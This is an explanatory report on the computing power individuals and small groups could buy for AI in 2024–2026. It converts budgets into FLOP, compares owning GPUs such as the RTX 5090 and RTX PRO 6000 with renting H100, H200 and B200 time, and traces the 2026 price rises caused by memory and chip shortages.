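# How much AI computing power individuals and small groups can buy, 2024–2026

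## How a sum of money becomes computation

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, and building or using one consists mostly of multiplying and adding. Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games. Shops sell the smaller ones, and cloud companies rent out the larger ones by the hour. More arithmetic tends to make better models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computation to train it, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. No ordinary person can buy as much computation as the companies that train the most capable models, but individuals and small groups can still buy a fair amount. How much they can buy limits which models they can train, adapt or run themselves.

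### Units and terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s means operations per second. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a rate, so a slow chip can do the same work as a fast one if it runs for longer. Chip makers blur this distinction by writing speeds as TFLOPS, meaning trillions of operations per second (10¹² FLOP/s). *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP, as chip specifications usually do, and warns that some measuring software counts the pair as one.

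A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Before the model processes a text, software cuts it into fragments of words called tokens. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then adapts the model, for example to follow instructions or write code. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

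Pretraining has usually taken most of the computation, but there are exceptions. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 GPUs in 21.9 days. Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, then took four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, more than twice the chip time of pretraining.

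### From dollars to FLOP

Rental companies charge by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Two lines of arithmetic lead from a sum of money to an amount of computation:

GPU-hours = dollars ÷ price per GPU-hour

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum rate, and utilisation is the share of that rate that a real job achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the same arithmetic to work out how much computation went into published models. For example, OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At that chip's peak of 125 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, this comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

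The H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA announced in 2022, has a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s in the most common training format. At 40% utilisation, it performs 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, in an hour. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an account of training a small language model cheaply at Tsinghua University, cites a price of $4.00 an hour for the H200, listed on a public rental platform on 16 August 2026. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. At that price, a dollar buys a quarter of a GPU-hour, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

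The amount of computation a dollar buys changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. That estimate is based on theoretical peak speeds and the prices the chips' first owners paid, so hourly rental prices don't necessarily follow the same trend.

### Peak speed, number formats and datasheets

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The BF16 format uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers take up less memory, and the chip can process more of them per second. According to NVIDIA (2022), FP8 halves the storage and doubles the speed compared with BF16 on the H100. For the RTX 5090, a gaming card, NVIDIA lists 209.5 TFLOP/s in BF16, 419 in FP8 and 1,676 in FP4.

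Using fewer bits also makes rounding coarser, which can spoil training, and the practical speedup is smaller than the datasheet ratio. When Luo and colleagues trained matched models in BF16 and FP8, the FP8 versions were very slightly worse (the loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.003 to 0.004 higher). At the 1.7-billion-parameter scale, FP8 training ran 1.36 times as fast rather than twice as fast, because only 72% of the arithmetic used FP8 and converting between formats takes time. Epoch AI does not adjust the FLOP counts in its records for number format, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers.

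NVIDIA's advertised speeds can be much higher than a chip's dense BF16 speed. Its *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises "3352 AI TOPS", which is sixteen times the card's BF16 speed. A factor of eight comes from quoting the speed in FP4 instead of BF16. The other factor of two comes from sparsity, a feature that doubles the rate when a model's numbers contain zeros in a suitable pattern, and which Epoch AI considers relevant only to inference. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet also assumes sparsity, marked by an asterisk, when it lists BF16 at 1,979 TFLOP/s, and the dense figure is half that. The datasheet also lists a version of the H100 for standard PCIe slots, which runs at about three quarters of the speed.

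Differences in number format also distort comparisons between generations of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* attributes a big part of the RTX 5090's advertised gain over the RTX 4090 to FP4, a 4-bit format, and puts the like-for-like improvement at 27%.

### Utilisation

Engineers compute utilisation by multiplying the tokens a job processes per second by the FLOP each token requires, then dividing by the chip's peak. The "GPU utilisation" on a monitoring screen is a different measure, which can stay high while the chip mostly waits for data from memory, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains. The usual reason real jobs fall short of the peak is that the arithmetic units are waiting for data from memory or results from other GPUs.

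Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilization for large training runs, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests aiming above 40% as a rule of thumb. Recent measurements vary more widely. Reflection AI reached 21% in steady pretraining, 18% including the slow warm-up after restarts, and 7.7% when it trained Beam on passages of 512,000 tokens. Luo and colleagues report about 73% on 24 gaming cards.

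Part of this gap comes from the choice of peak used to calculate utilisation. Luo and colleagues divided by a blended peak of 327 TFLOP/s, weighted for their mixture of FP8 and BF16. Against the BF16 peak alone, their measured 238 TFLOP/s would be a utilisation of 114%, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret without the peak behind it.

Beginners will probably get less than 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's older guide cites a subjective estimate of 10% for people who do not try hard to optimise. It also reports that a few PhD students, when asked how they tuned their training runs, answered roughly "I press the train button and wait". Because useful computation is proportional to utilisation, a drop from 40% to 10% quadruples the cost of a given training run.

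### Two rules of thumb

The chain above gives the supply of computation. For the demand, two rules do most of the work, and both go back to Kaplan and colleagues:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. For every layer, it computes one set of corrections for the parameters and another to pass back to the previous layer. Each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four FLOP per parameter, for a total of about six per token.

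Training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, for example, takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation does 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the job takes about 303,000 seconds, or 84 hours, and costs about $340 at $4.00 an hour. At Reflection AI's 21% utilisation, it would take 160 hours.

Luo and colleagues published enough detail to check the training rule against hardware measurements. They trained a model with about 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the rule gives 1.68 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying their GPU-hours by the speeds they measured gives 1.66 × 10²². This close match overstates the rule's accuracy, because some of its errors cancel here.

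One source of error is the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, so Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the parameter count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that *Chinchilla*, an influential 2022 study, counted them. In small models, embeddings can be a large share of the total parameter count.

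The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. The fuller formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds 12 × layers × width × text length to the six FLOP per parameter, where width is how many numbers represent each token. For a standard model with a width of 2,048, this extra term would equal the rest of the computation when the text is about 12,000 tokens long. Kaplan and colleagues' own figure for the attention term is half as large. In Reflection AI's pretraining setup, attention made up about 2% of the total computation.

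The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion of them for any one token. Generating a token therefore takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, though the machine must still hold all 501.3 billion parameters in memory. The training rule also uses the active parameter count.

The inference rule is a poor guide to time or money. To write one token for one user, a GPU has to read every active parameter from its memory. A billion parameters in BF16 occupy 2 gigabytes, and the H100 reads about 3 terabytes per second, so it can write about 1,500 tokens a second, though its arithmetic units could in principle handle nearly 500,000. Serving many requests at once narrows the gap, because one reading of the parameters serves them all. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline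 for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that utilisation for the audio model *Bagpiper* was 0.096% when a single H100 handled requests one after another, and 9.95% when many were handled together.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

Two groups with the same number of FLOP can end up with very different models, or none. Memory is often the first obstacle. Even at eight bits per parameter, Beam needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, while an H100 has 80 and an RTX 5090 has 32. Training needs additional memory for intermediate results.

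Interconnect, the links over which GPUs exchange data, limits how many chips can usefully work on one job. The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, the fast connection that gives an H200 about seven times the bandwidth to other GPUs. Luo and colleagues had to modify NVIDIA's driver software to fully use the slower links.

Text is plentiful, but someone also has to filter it, remove duplicates and choose the mixture. Luo and colleagues trained a series of small trial models to decide which sources to use. Skill matters mostly because it raises utilisation and avoids having to redo the work.

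Failures use up paid hours. Reflection AI recovered from 103 interruptions in its 21.9-day run, typically losing about an hour each time, and the training steps kept in the final model took up 77% of the elapsed time. Published costs usually exclude such losses and earlier experiments. Luo and colleagues state that their headline figure of $6,900 covers one clean rerun of the final recipe and excludes failed runs, data preparation, trial models and wages.

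### Four budgets

From here on, this report uses four sums as reference points. A determined hobbyist or a student might spend about $5,000 from savings. A university laboratory with a modest grant, or a few well-paid friends, could find $100,000. The typical buyer at $1 million is a funded research group, a non-profit organisation or a very young company, and at $10 million it is a start-up with investors or one rich individual. The table converts each sum into computation at the August 2026 listing price of $4.00 per GPU-hour, assuming 40% utilisation in BF16. The last column assumes 20 tokens per parameter, as in the worked example.

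| Budget | GPU-hours | GPUs running for 30 days | FLOP | Parameters, at 20 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,250 | about 2 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 4 billion |
| $100,000 | 25,000 | 35 | 3.6 × 10²² | 17 billion |
| $1 million | 250,000 | 350 | 3.6 × 10²³ | 54 billion |
| $10 million | 2.5 million | 3,500 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 170 billion |

The table's figures are order-of-magnitude estimates and can be too low or too high. Luo and colleagues got about seven times as many FLOP per dollar as the table gives. They trained largely in FP8 and priced their own gaming cards at $0.31 an hour, which spreads the cost of hardware and electricity over five years. For the largest budgets, the table probably overstates how much computation the money buys. Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the training rule, close to the figure in the $10 million row, but Reflection AI needed roughly three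 times the chip time that 40% utilisation would imply. The parameter column is not a forecast of model size, since developers now often train smaller models on far more text. Luo and colleagues used about 700 tokens per parameter.

There is also no natural line between a small group and a start-up. Five people with $10 million from investors are a small group, but they are legally a company too. Luo and colleagues call themselves a "poor lab", but they used computing resources that Yanfu Investments provided and ran the later part of their training on 96 GPUs. The tiers are therefore based on the amount of money available, which can at least be counted, rather than on who holds it.

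## Buying graphics cards and desktop machines

For a few thousand dollars, a person can buy a machine that trains small AI models at home. The options are gaming cards, professional cards that use the same chips, second-hand data-centre cards, and small desktop computers with a large shared memory. Prices rose so steeply in 2026 that advice from 2025 about which to buy no longer holds.

### What a person can own

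| Machine | Peak BF16 speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Maximum power (W) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 24 | 1,008 | 450 | $1,599 (list, October 2022) |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 32 | 1,792 | 575 | $1,999 (list, January 2025); about $6,500 (shops, December 2026) |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 500 | 96 | 1,792 | 600 | $8,565 (shops, April 2025); about $16,000 (December 2026) |
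| A100 80 GB, used | 312 | 80 | 1,935 | 300 | no standard price |
| DGX Spark | about 125 | 128 | 273 | 240 | $3,999 (list, October 2025); $6,950 (October 2026) |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | not published | up to 512 | 819 | 270 | $9,499 with 512 GB (list, March 2025) |

NVIDIA's professional card, the RTX PRO 6000, has an advertised speed of 4,000 "AI TOPS", according to *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell подорожала до $16 000* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Dividing by two to remove the speedup from sparsity and by four to convert from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers gives about 500 TFLOP/s. The RTX 5090's advertised speed must be divided by sixteen instead of eight, because NVIDIA halves the speed of its gaming cards when they add up results in 32-bit precision, as training normally requires. The two cards use the same chip, but the professional one is about 2.4 times as fast for training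 and has three times the memory.

The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer whose main processor and GPU share 128 GB of memory. Apple's Mac Studio has a similar design. Both can hold models far too large for a gaming card, but they run them slowly. ASCII.jp's *NVIDIA、64GB版「DGX Spark」約79万円から 128GB版の発売時より高価格に* (2026) lists the Spark's memory bandwidth as 273 GB/s, less than a sixth of the RTX 5090's. This low bandwidth limits how fast the Spark can generate text, and its slow arithmetic makes it a poor choice for long training runs.

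Used data-centre cards are harder to judge. An A100, NVIDIA's main AI chip from 2020, is still faster than the RTX 5090 in BF16 and has two and a half times the memory. But it doesn't support FP8, and it has no fans because it relies on a server's airflow. Many A100s are also modules that don't fit a desktop slot. On speed alone, an A100 is worth up to about $9,700 when an RTX 5090 costs $6,500, but a sensible buyer would pay much less for an old card without a warranty. The V100, a generation older, doesn't support BF16 at all.

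### The price of an RTX 5090

NVIDIA announced the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999. The cheapest one in the United States cost $2,250 in September 2025 and $4,999 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Most of that rise came in 2026. TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026) put the late-August price at around $4,900, up 20% in a month and 41% since February, which implies about $3,500 in February.

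NVIDIA never changed the RTX 5090's list price. At QuakeCon 2026, a gaming convention, it sold a limited number of the cards for $1,999. Some buyers calculated that flying across the United States to get one could cost less than buying at a local shop, as iXBT reported in *«GeForce RTX 5090 за $2000» на самом деле стоит уже $4700* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, from 14 September, found the card only from third-party sellers on Newegg and Amazon, most of them asking between $6,500 and $9,500. The cheapest offer, at $6,395, came from a seller with recent complaints about orders that never arrived. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* reported asking prices as high as $12,000.

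That last figure is a poor guide to the price of an ordinary card. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* (2026) found a gold-plated special edition at $11,999, while the cheapest ordinary model cost $6,549. The monthly survey by the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed is a better guide to the peak. According to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), the surveyors find the cheapest model in each of ten countries and check that a shop has it in stock. DonanımHaber's *Dünya genelinde ekran kartı fiyatları uçuşa geçti* relays the survey's US prices, which rose from $6,890 in September to $9,400 in October.

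The spike didn't last. By 15 November Newegg listed 21 models starting at $6,599 and sold 11 of them itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Resellers then lost much of their pricing power. NDTV Profit's *Is Nvidia RTX 5090 Scalping Bubble Bursting?* (2026) cites a fall of about 21% in resale prices over two weeks. A Canadian reseller offered more than 20 cards at C$9,500 each while Newegg's Canadian shop was selling a new one with a warranty for a dollar less, according to eTeknix's *Scalpers List $140K in RTX 5090s as Retailers Cut Prices*.

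The latest US figure is Hardware Unboxed's estimate of about $6,500, reported in early December by GSMinfo's *Найкращі відеокарти листопада 2026 року* (2026). It matches a Newegg offer of $6,499.99 in TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026). In Germany, the cheapest card cost €7,176 on 30 November, according to Hardwareluxx's *Die Preise fallen wieder, die Frage ist wie weit* (2026). That is about €6,030 before value-added tax. Prices for ten models there had fallen 10–19% from their peaks of the previous fortnight.

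These are all sellers' asking prices, not what buyers paid. The difference probably matters most for September and October, when few cards were on sale and many sellers were unknown.

### The shortage behind the rise

Graphics cards use GDDR7 memory. Data-centre AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor and earns its makers higher margins. According to Tom's Hardware's October report, memory manufacturers have moved production lines to HBM for AI data centres, which leaves less capacity for graphics card memory.

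The effect is clearest in desktop machines. In February 2026 NVIDIA raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699, citing constrained memory supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*. By October the price had reached $6,950. NVIDIA then introduced a 64 GB version, with half the memory, starting at $4,999, $1,000 more than the full version cost a year earlier. The cheaper model is otherwise identical, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* notes, and 128 GB machines sold for roughly $7,000 to $9,000 at the time.

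Memory costs alone don't explain the rise in card prices, however. Megaobzor's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell очень сильно подорожала* puts a 3 GB GDDR7 chip at $60–70 in late July 2026. An RTX PRO 6000 has 32 of them, so its memory cost $1,920–2,240. Even if that memory had been free in 2025, it would account for less than a third of the card's price increase since launch, which was about $7,400. At the same cost per gigabyte, the RTX 5090's 32 GB would cost about $640–750, while the card's price had risen by $3,000 by September. Megaobzor is a small site and gives no source for the chip price, but the true price would have to be three or four times as high to change the conclusion.

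The rest is mostly scarcity of the cards themselves. GSMinfo cites Hardware Unboxed as saying that NVIDIA directs most of the chips that could go into an RTX 5090 to the RTX PRO 6000 and other AI products. eTeknix claims that production of the RTX 5090 has stopped. The return of 21 models to Newegg doesn't rule that out, since shops could be selling old stock. However, TechSpot describes supply only as "constrained".

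Nasir (2026), in *Nvidia doubles RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell's MSRP to a staggering $16,000*, found the professional card in August at $13,998 on Newegg and $15,499 at B&H. NVIDIA's own shop listed it at $16,000 but had none in stock, according to iXBT. By December, Hardware Unboxed estimated the going price at $16,000.

The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has lost its price advantage over the professional RTX PRO 6000. In 2025 a buyer paid about $11 per TFLOP/s for an RTX 5090 at $2,250, against $17 for an RTX PRO 6000. At December 2026 prices, both cost about $31–32 per TFLOP/s. The professional card now costs less per gigabyte of memory, $167 against $203, and uses less than half the electricity for the same BF16 work. Someone with $16,000 now has little reason to buy two gaming cards for training, unless the job runs in FP8 or FP4, where the gaming card's disadvantage can be smaller.

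### One card for one year

A year has 31.5 million seconds. An RTX 5090 at 40% utilisation therefore performs

209.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

in a year of uninterrupted work. By the training rule, that is enough to train a model with one billion parameters on 440 billion tokens. It is also about one and a half times what $5,000 of rented H200 time provides. A skilled owner can do better: at the 238 TFLOP/s that Luo and colleagues measured with their mixture of FP8 and BF16, the same year would yield 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

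Running nonstop at its full 575 watts, the card uses 5,037 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. The processor, the fans and losses in the power supply add perhaps 150 watts, which brings the whole machine to about 6,350 kWh. At $0.18 per kWh, roughly what a US household pays, the electricity costs about $1,140 a year, or $0.13 an hour. At $0.40, closer to German household rates, it costs about $2,500 a year.

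The rest of the machine costs much less than the card. TechRadar's *The Nvidia RTX 5090 Founder's Edition costs $8,000* describes a complete PC with an RTX 5090, 32 GB of ordinary memory and a 2-terabyte drive for $7,999 on Cyber Monday 2026. Subtracting $6,500 for the card leaves about $1,500 for everything else. The article compares the PC with NVIDIA's in-house version of the card, which by itself cost $8,000, about the same as the whole PC.

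### When owning becomes cheaper than renting

An owner pays a large sum at the start and then only for electricity. A renter pays the full rate every hour. The two costs are equal after

purchase price ÷ (rental price per hour − electricity per hour)

hours of use. The rental price has to be for the same amount of computation. An H200 at the August 2026 listing price of $4.00 an hour has 4.7 times the BF16 speed of an RTX 5090, so renting the equivalent of one RTX 5090 costs about $0.85 an hour.

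An $8,000 machine that uses $0.13 of electricity an hour breaks even after about 11,200 hours, or 15 months of running day and night. To reach that point within a three-year life, the owner would have to keep the machine busy 42% of the time, about ten hours a day, so someone who trains a model only on occasional weekends would not break even.

Break-even time depends heavily on when the owner bought the card. With the same $1,500 for the rest of the machine, it is seven months at the September 2025 card price of $2,250 and 21 months at the October 2026 price of $9,400. The rental price matters even more, because the owner's electricity cost stays the same when rental prices fall. If a renter can find the same speed for half as much, break-even time rises from 15 months to just over three years. German electricity rates would raise the 15 months to about 20.

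Reselling the machine for half its purchase price halves the break-even time, but owners cannot count on that resale price after 2026. A card that cost $9,400 in October was about $2,900 cheaper in December, and the difference would have paid for more than 3,400 hours of equivalent rental.

For heavy users, owning is still cheaper. Five years of uninterrupted use at December 2026 prices works out at about $0.31 an hour, which happens to match the figure Luo and colleagues used for their own cards. The calculation assumes that nothing breaks and that the owner always has work for the card. A job that needs more than 32 GB of memory may run on a rented H200, which has 141 GB, but not on the owned card.

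### From one card to many

A second card doubles the available computing power, but the two 32 GB memories remain separate. The standard method of training needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its correction and the optimiser's running averages. A model with two billion parameters therefore fills an RTX 5090's memory before the software stores any intermediate results. To train anything larger, the owner must move some of these numbers to the computer's main memory or split the model across cards, which then exchange data constantly.

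Gaming cards exchange data with each other slowly. The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, so it has to send everything through the slower PCIe slot. Ordinary desktop processors provide only enough connections to run one graphics slot at full speed, so two cards usually get half the bandwidth each. A machine with four cards needs a more expensive workstation processor and motherboard. Some older cards can exchange data faster. For example, owners can join two A100s with an NVLink bridge.

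The DGX Spark has fast built-in networking. Two linked units can hold a model in 256 GB of combined memory, or 128 GB for the smaller version. But the link runs at up to 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second, which is slower than a full PCIe slot, so it helps mainly when a model is too large for one machine.

House wiring sets the next limit. A standard US circuit supplies 15 amperes at 120 volts, or 1,800 watts, but the electrical code allows only 80% of that, or 1,440 watts, for loads that run for hours. A machine with two RTX 5090s draws around 1,300 to 1,400 watts, so a third card needs new wiring or a second circuit. European circuits of 230 volts and 16 amperes carry about twice as much power as US ones, enough for four or five cards.

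Owners can run more cards on one circuit by accepting slower ones. The RTX PRO 6000 also comes in a "Max-Q" version that draws at most 300 watts. One US circuit can power four of these, which have 384 GB of memory in total and would cost about $64,000 at the December price of the standard version. Owners of gaming cards can get part of the same benefit by lowering the power limit in software, which usually reduces speed by a smaller percentage than it reduces power use.

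All of this electricity ends up as heat in the room. Two RTX 5090s running day and night produce about as much heat as a portable electric heater on a high setting. The heat may be useful in winter, but in summer an air conditioner has to remove it, which can add a third to the electricity bill. The fans are loud enough that few people would want to sleep next to them. Used data-centre cards need server fans, which are even louder.

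### What the four budgets buy

The table includes only the cost of the cards. For the RTX 5090, it uses the cheapest US shop prices in September 2025 and December 2026, and for the RTX PRO 6000, it uses the launch price and the December 2026 price.

| Budget | RTX 5090 at $2,250 (2025) | RTX 5090 at $6,500 (2026) | RTX PRO 6000 at $8,565 (2025) | RTX PRO 6000 at $16,000 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
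| $5,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 44 | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| $1 million | 444 | 153 | 116 | 62 |
| $10 million | 4,444 | 1,538 | 1,167 | 625 |

The smallest budget lost the most buying power. In 2025 a student with $5,000 could build a complete machine with one RTX 5090 and have about $1,250 left for electricity. In December 2026 the same student couldn't afford the card. That budget can still buy an older gaming card, rented time, or a 64 GB DGX Spark if it still sells for $4,999.

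Ownership is still practical with a budget of $100,000. Ten complete machines with one RTX 5090 each cost $80,000 to buy and about $11,000 to run for a year, and they deliver 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in that year. Renting H200s with the same budget provides 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, but the owner still has ten working machines at the end of the year. Together, the ten machines draw about 7 kilowatts, which is too much for a bedroom but manageable in a small office with suitable wiring.

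Buyers with the two largest budgets would run out of cards to buy before they ran out of money. In November 2026, a stock of just over 20 cards was unusual enough to make the news, and shop listings give no evidence that a buyer could get 1,500 at the advertised price. Luo and colleagues finished their training on 96 gaming cards, which would cost $624,000 at December 2026 prices, up from $216,000 in September 2025. At $8,000 for a complete machine, $10 million would buy 1,250 machines. Together they would draw about 900 kilowatts, so the buyer would also need a building that can supply that much power.

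## Renting GPUs by the hour

Renters pay nothing up front for hardware, need no new wiring and don't have to live with fan noise. Renting is also the usual way to use an H100 or anything faster, because those chips sit in servers built for data centres. But rental prices changed as sharply in 2026 as card prices did, and for part of the year small customers struggled to find GPUs to rent at any price.

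### Who rents out GPUs, and on what terms

The biggest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the general cloud companies known as hyperscalers. They rent out GPUs alongside storage, databases and other services, usually at high list prices. Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, known as neoclouds, concentrate on GPUs. On a GPU marketplace such as Vast.ai, many owners, from data centres to people with a spare computer, offer machines at prices they set. The categories overlap. Runpod, for instance, sells ordinary on-demand rental and also runs a "community cloud" of other people's machines. Some of these companies let customers start within minutes, while others first check who they are.

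The cheapest rentals are usually interruptible, meaning the provider can take the GPU back, sometimes at a few minutes' notice. A training job can tolerate this if it saves its state regularly. If it saves every half hour and takes 15 minutes to restart, each interruption wastes about half an hour of paid time on average. Four interruptions a day would then waste about 8% of the paid time, a small loss if the discount is 50%. The discount isn't guaranteed, however. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an article by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, customers in spring 2026 were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at AWS.

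Customers who rent GPUs on demand can stop whenever they choose. According to SemiAnalysis, providers seldom change their on-demand prices, lowering them when too many machines are idle and raising them when all are in use. In a shortage, machines therefore run out before prices rise.

Most of the money in the market goes into contracts, which run from three months to five years. Large specialist clouds prefer to rent for at least a year. AI laboratories dominate the four- and five-year deals, each of which can cover 24,000 to 48,000 or more of NVIDIA's newest GPUs. Customers typically pay 25% of the contract price in advance. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, renting a machine with eight H100s for a year costs about $165,000, with $41,000 due at the start.

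A customer with $5,000 is therefore limited to on-demand and interruptible rental. In practice, a customer with $100,000 has the same options, plus short reservations. In October 2025 this meant paying roughly 50% more than a contract customer. But the contract discount can disappear when buyers fear a shortage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts were not necessarily cheaper than on-demand rental, citing price curves from Silicon Data, which compiles GPU rents. Some businesses were paying extra to be sure of having chips later.

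### H100 prices from 2024 to late 2026

Of the relevant chips, the H100 has the longest public price record. The figures below come from the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column gives the range of the middle half of one-year contract prices. The composite index averages prices across many kinds of provider, with extra weight on the hyperscalers.

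| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | no figure | $5.78 |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out | no figure |

The middle of the contract price range for renting an H100 fell from $2.80 an hour in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, as is normal for ageing hardware. It then rose 38% in five months, to $2.35 by March 2026, although most people in the industry had expected it to keep falling as NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, reached data centres.

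SemiAnalysis attributes the turn mainly to demand from AI agents that write software, from image and video generators, and from companies serving open-weight models. The memory shortage also contributed. Server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost of memory, and some rental companies postponed or cancelled new data centres because the projects no longer made financial sense.

By autumn, prices for completed short-term rentals were rising too. An index of H100 transactions at specialist clouds stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, up 4.6% from a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised on-demand price that week was $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. Individual listings vary widely, and IntuitionLabs cites a range of $1.49 to $3.50 on specialist clouds in 2026. By 28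 November the H100 price had reached $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which gives "implied" prices without naming the index behind them.

The H100, a chip from 2022, therefore rented in late 2026 at about the same rate as under a one-year contract in early 2024. The two figures measure different things, but anyone who postponed a project in 2024 to wait for cheaper H100s would have had to rent them in 2025 to benefit.

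### The H200 and the B200

Rents for newer chips rose much faster. The B200, the standard data-centre GPU of the Blackwell generation, has a dense BF16 speed of about 2,250 TFLOP/s, a little over twice the H100's. Tomasz Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, put the rent of a Blackwell chip at $4.08 an hour in mid-April, up 48% from two months before. In another post, he reported that the B200's hourly rent rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later on the price index of Ornn, a company that tracks GPU rents. Over the same weeks, the B200's premium over the H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the H200's rent rose from about $2.03 to $3.15.

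By August, the H200's listing price was $4.00 an hour. EconoTimes reported hourly prices for 28 November of $6.88 for the H200 (up 14.7% in one week), $9.52 for the B200, and $10.85 for the B300, a later Blackwell chip with more memory.

Another report supports the H200 figure. TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* describes a note that SemiAnalysis sent its clients the same week. SpaceX, which also rents out AI chips, was offering H200s for early 2027 at about $5, some 23% below that Monday's transaction price. That puts the transaction price at about $6.50, between the $6.00 and $6.88 that EconoTimes' figures imply for the Saturdays before and after.

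The $9.52 for the B200 is less certain. It can be compared only roughly with Ornn's index. Ornn's B200 price fell about 23% below its January level in the first quarter, and by autumn it was 111% to 120% above the January level, depending on which press report is right. If the low point was the $2.31 of early March, the price was about $3.00 in January and $6.30 to $6.60 in autumn. The November figure of $9.52 is about 45–50% higher than the autumn price. Ornn's B200 price fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, so a rise large enough to explain the difference would have had to come mostly before 8 November.

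However, CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that SpaceX had just cut its price for small, short-term clusters of B200s and B300s from about $15 to between $10 and $12. If a large provider can ask $10 after a price cut, $9.52 is plausible for a short rental. As an estimate of the market price, though, a range of $6.50 to $9.50 fits the evidence better.

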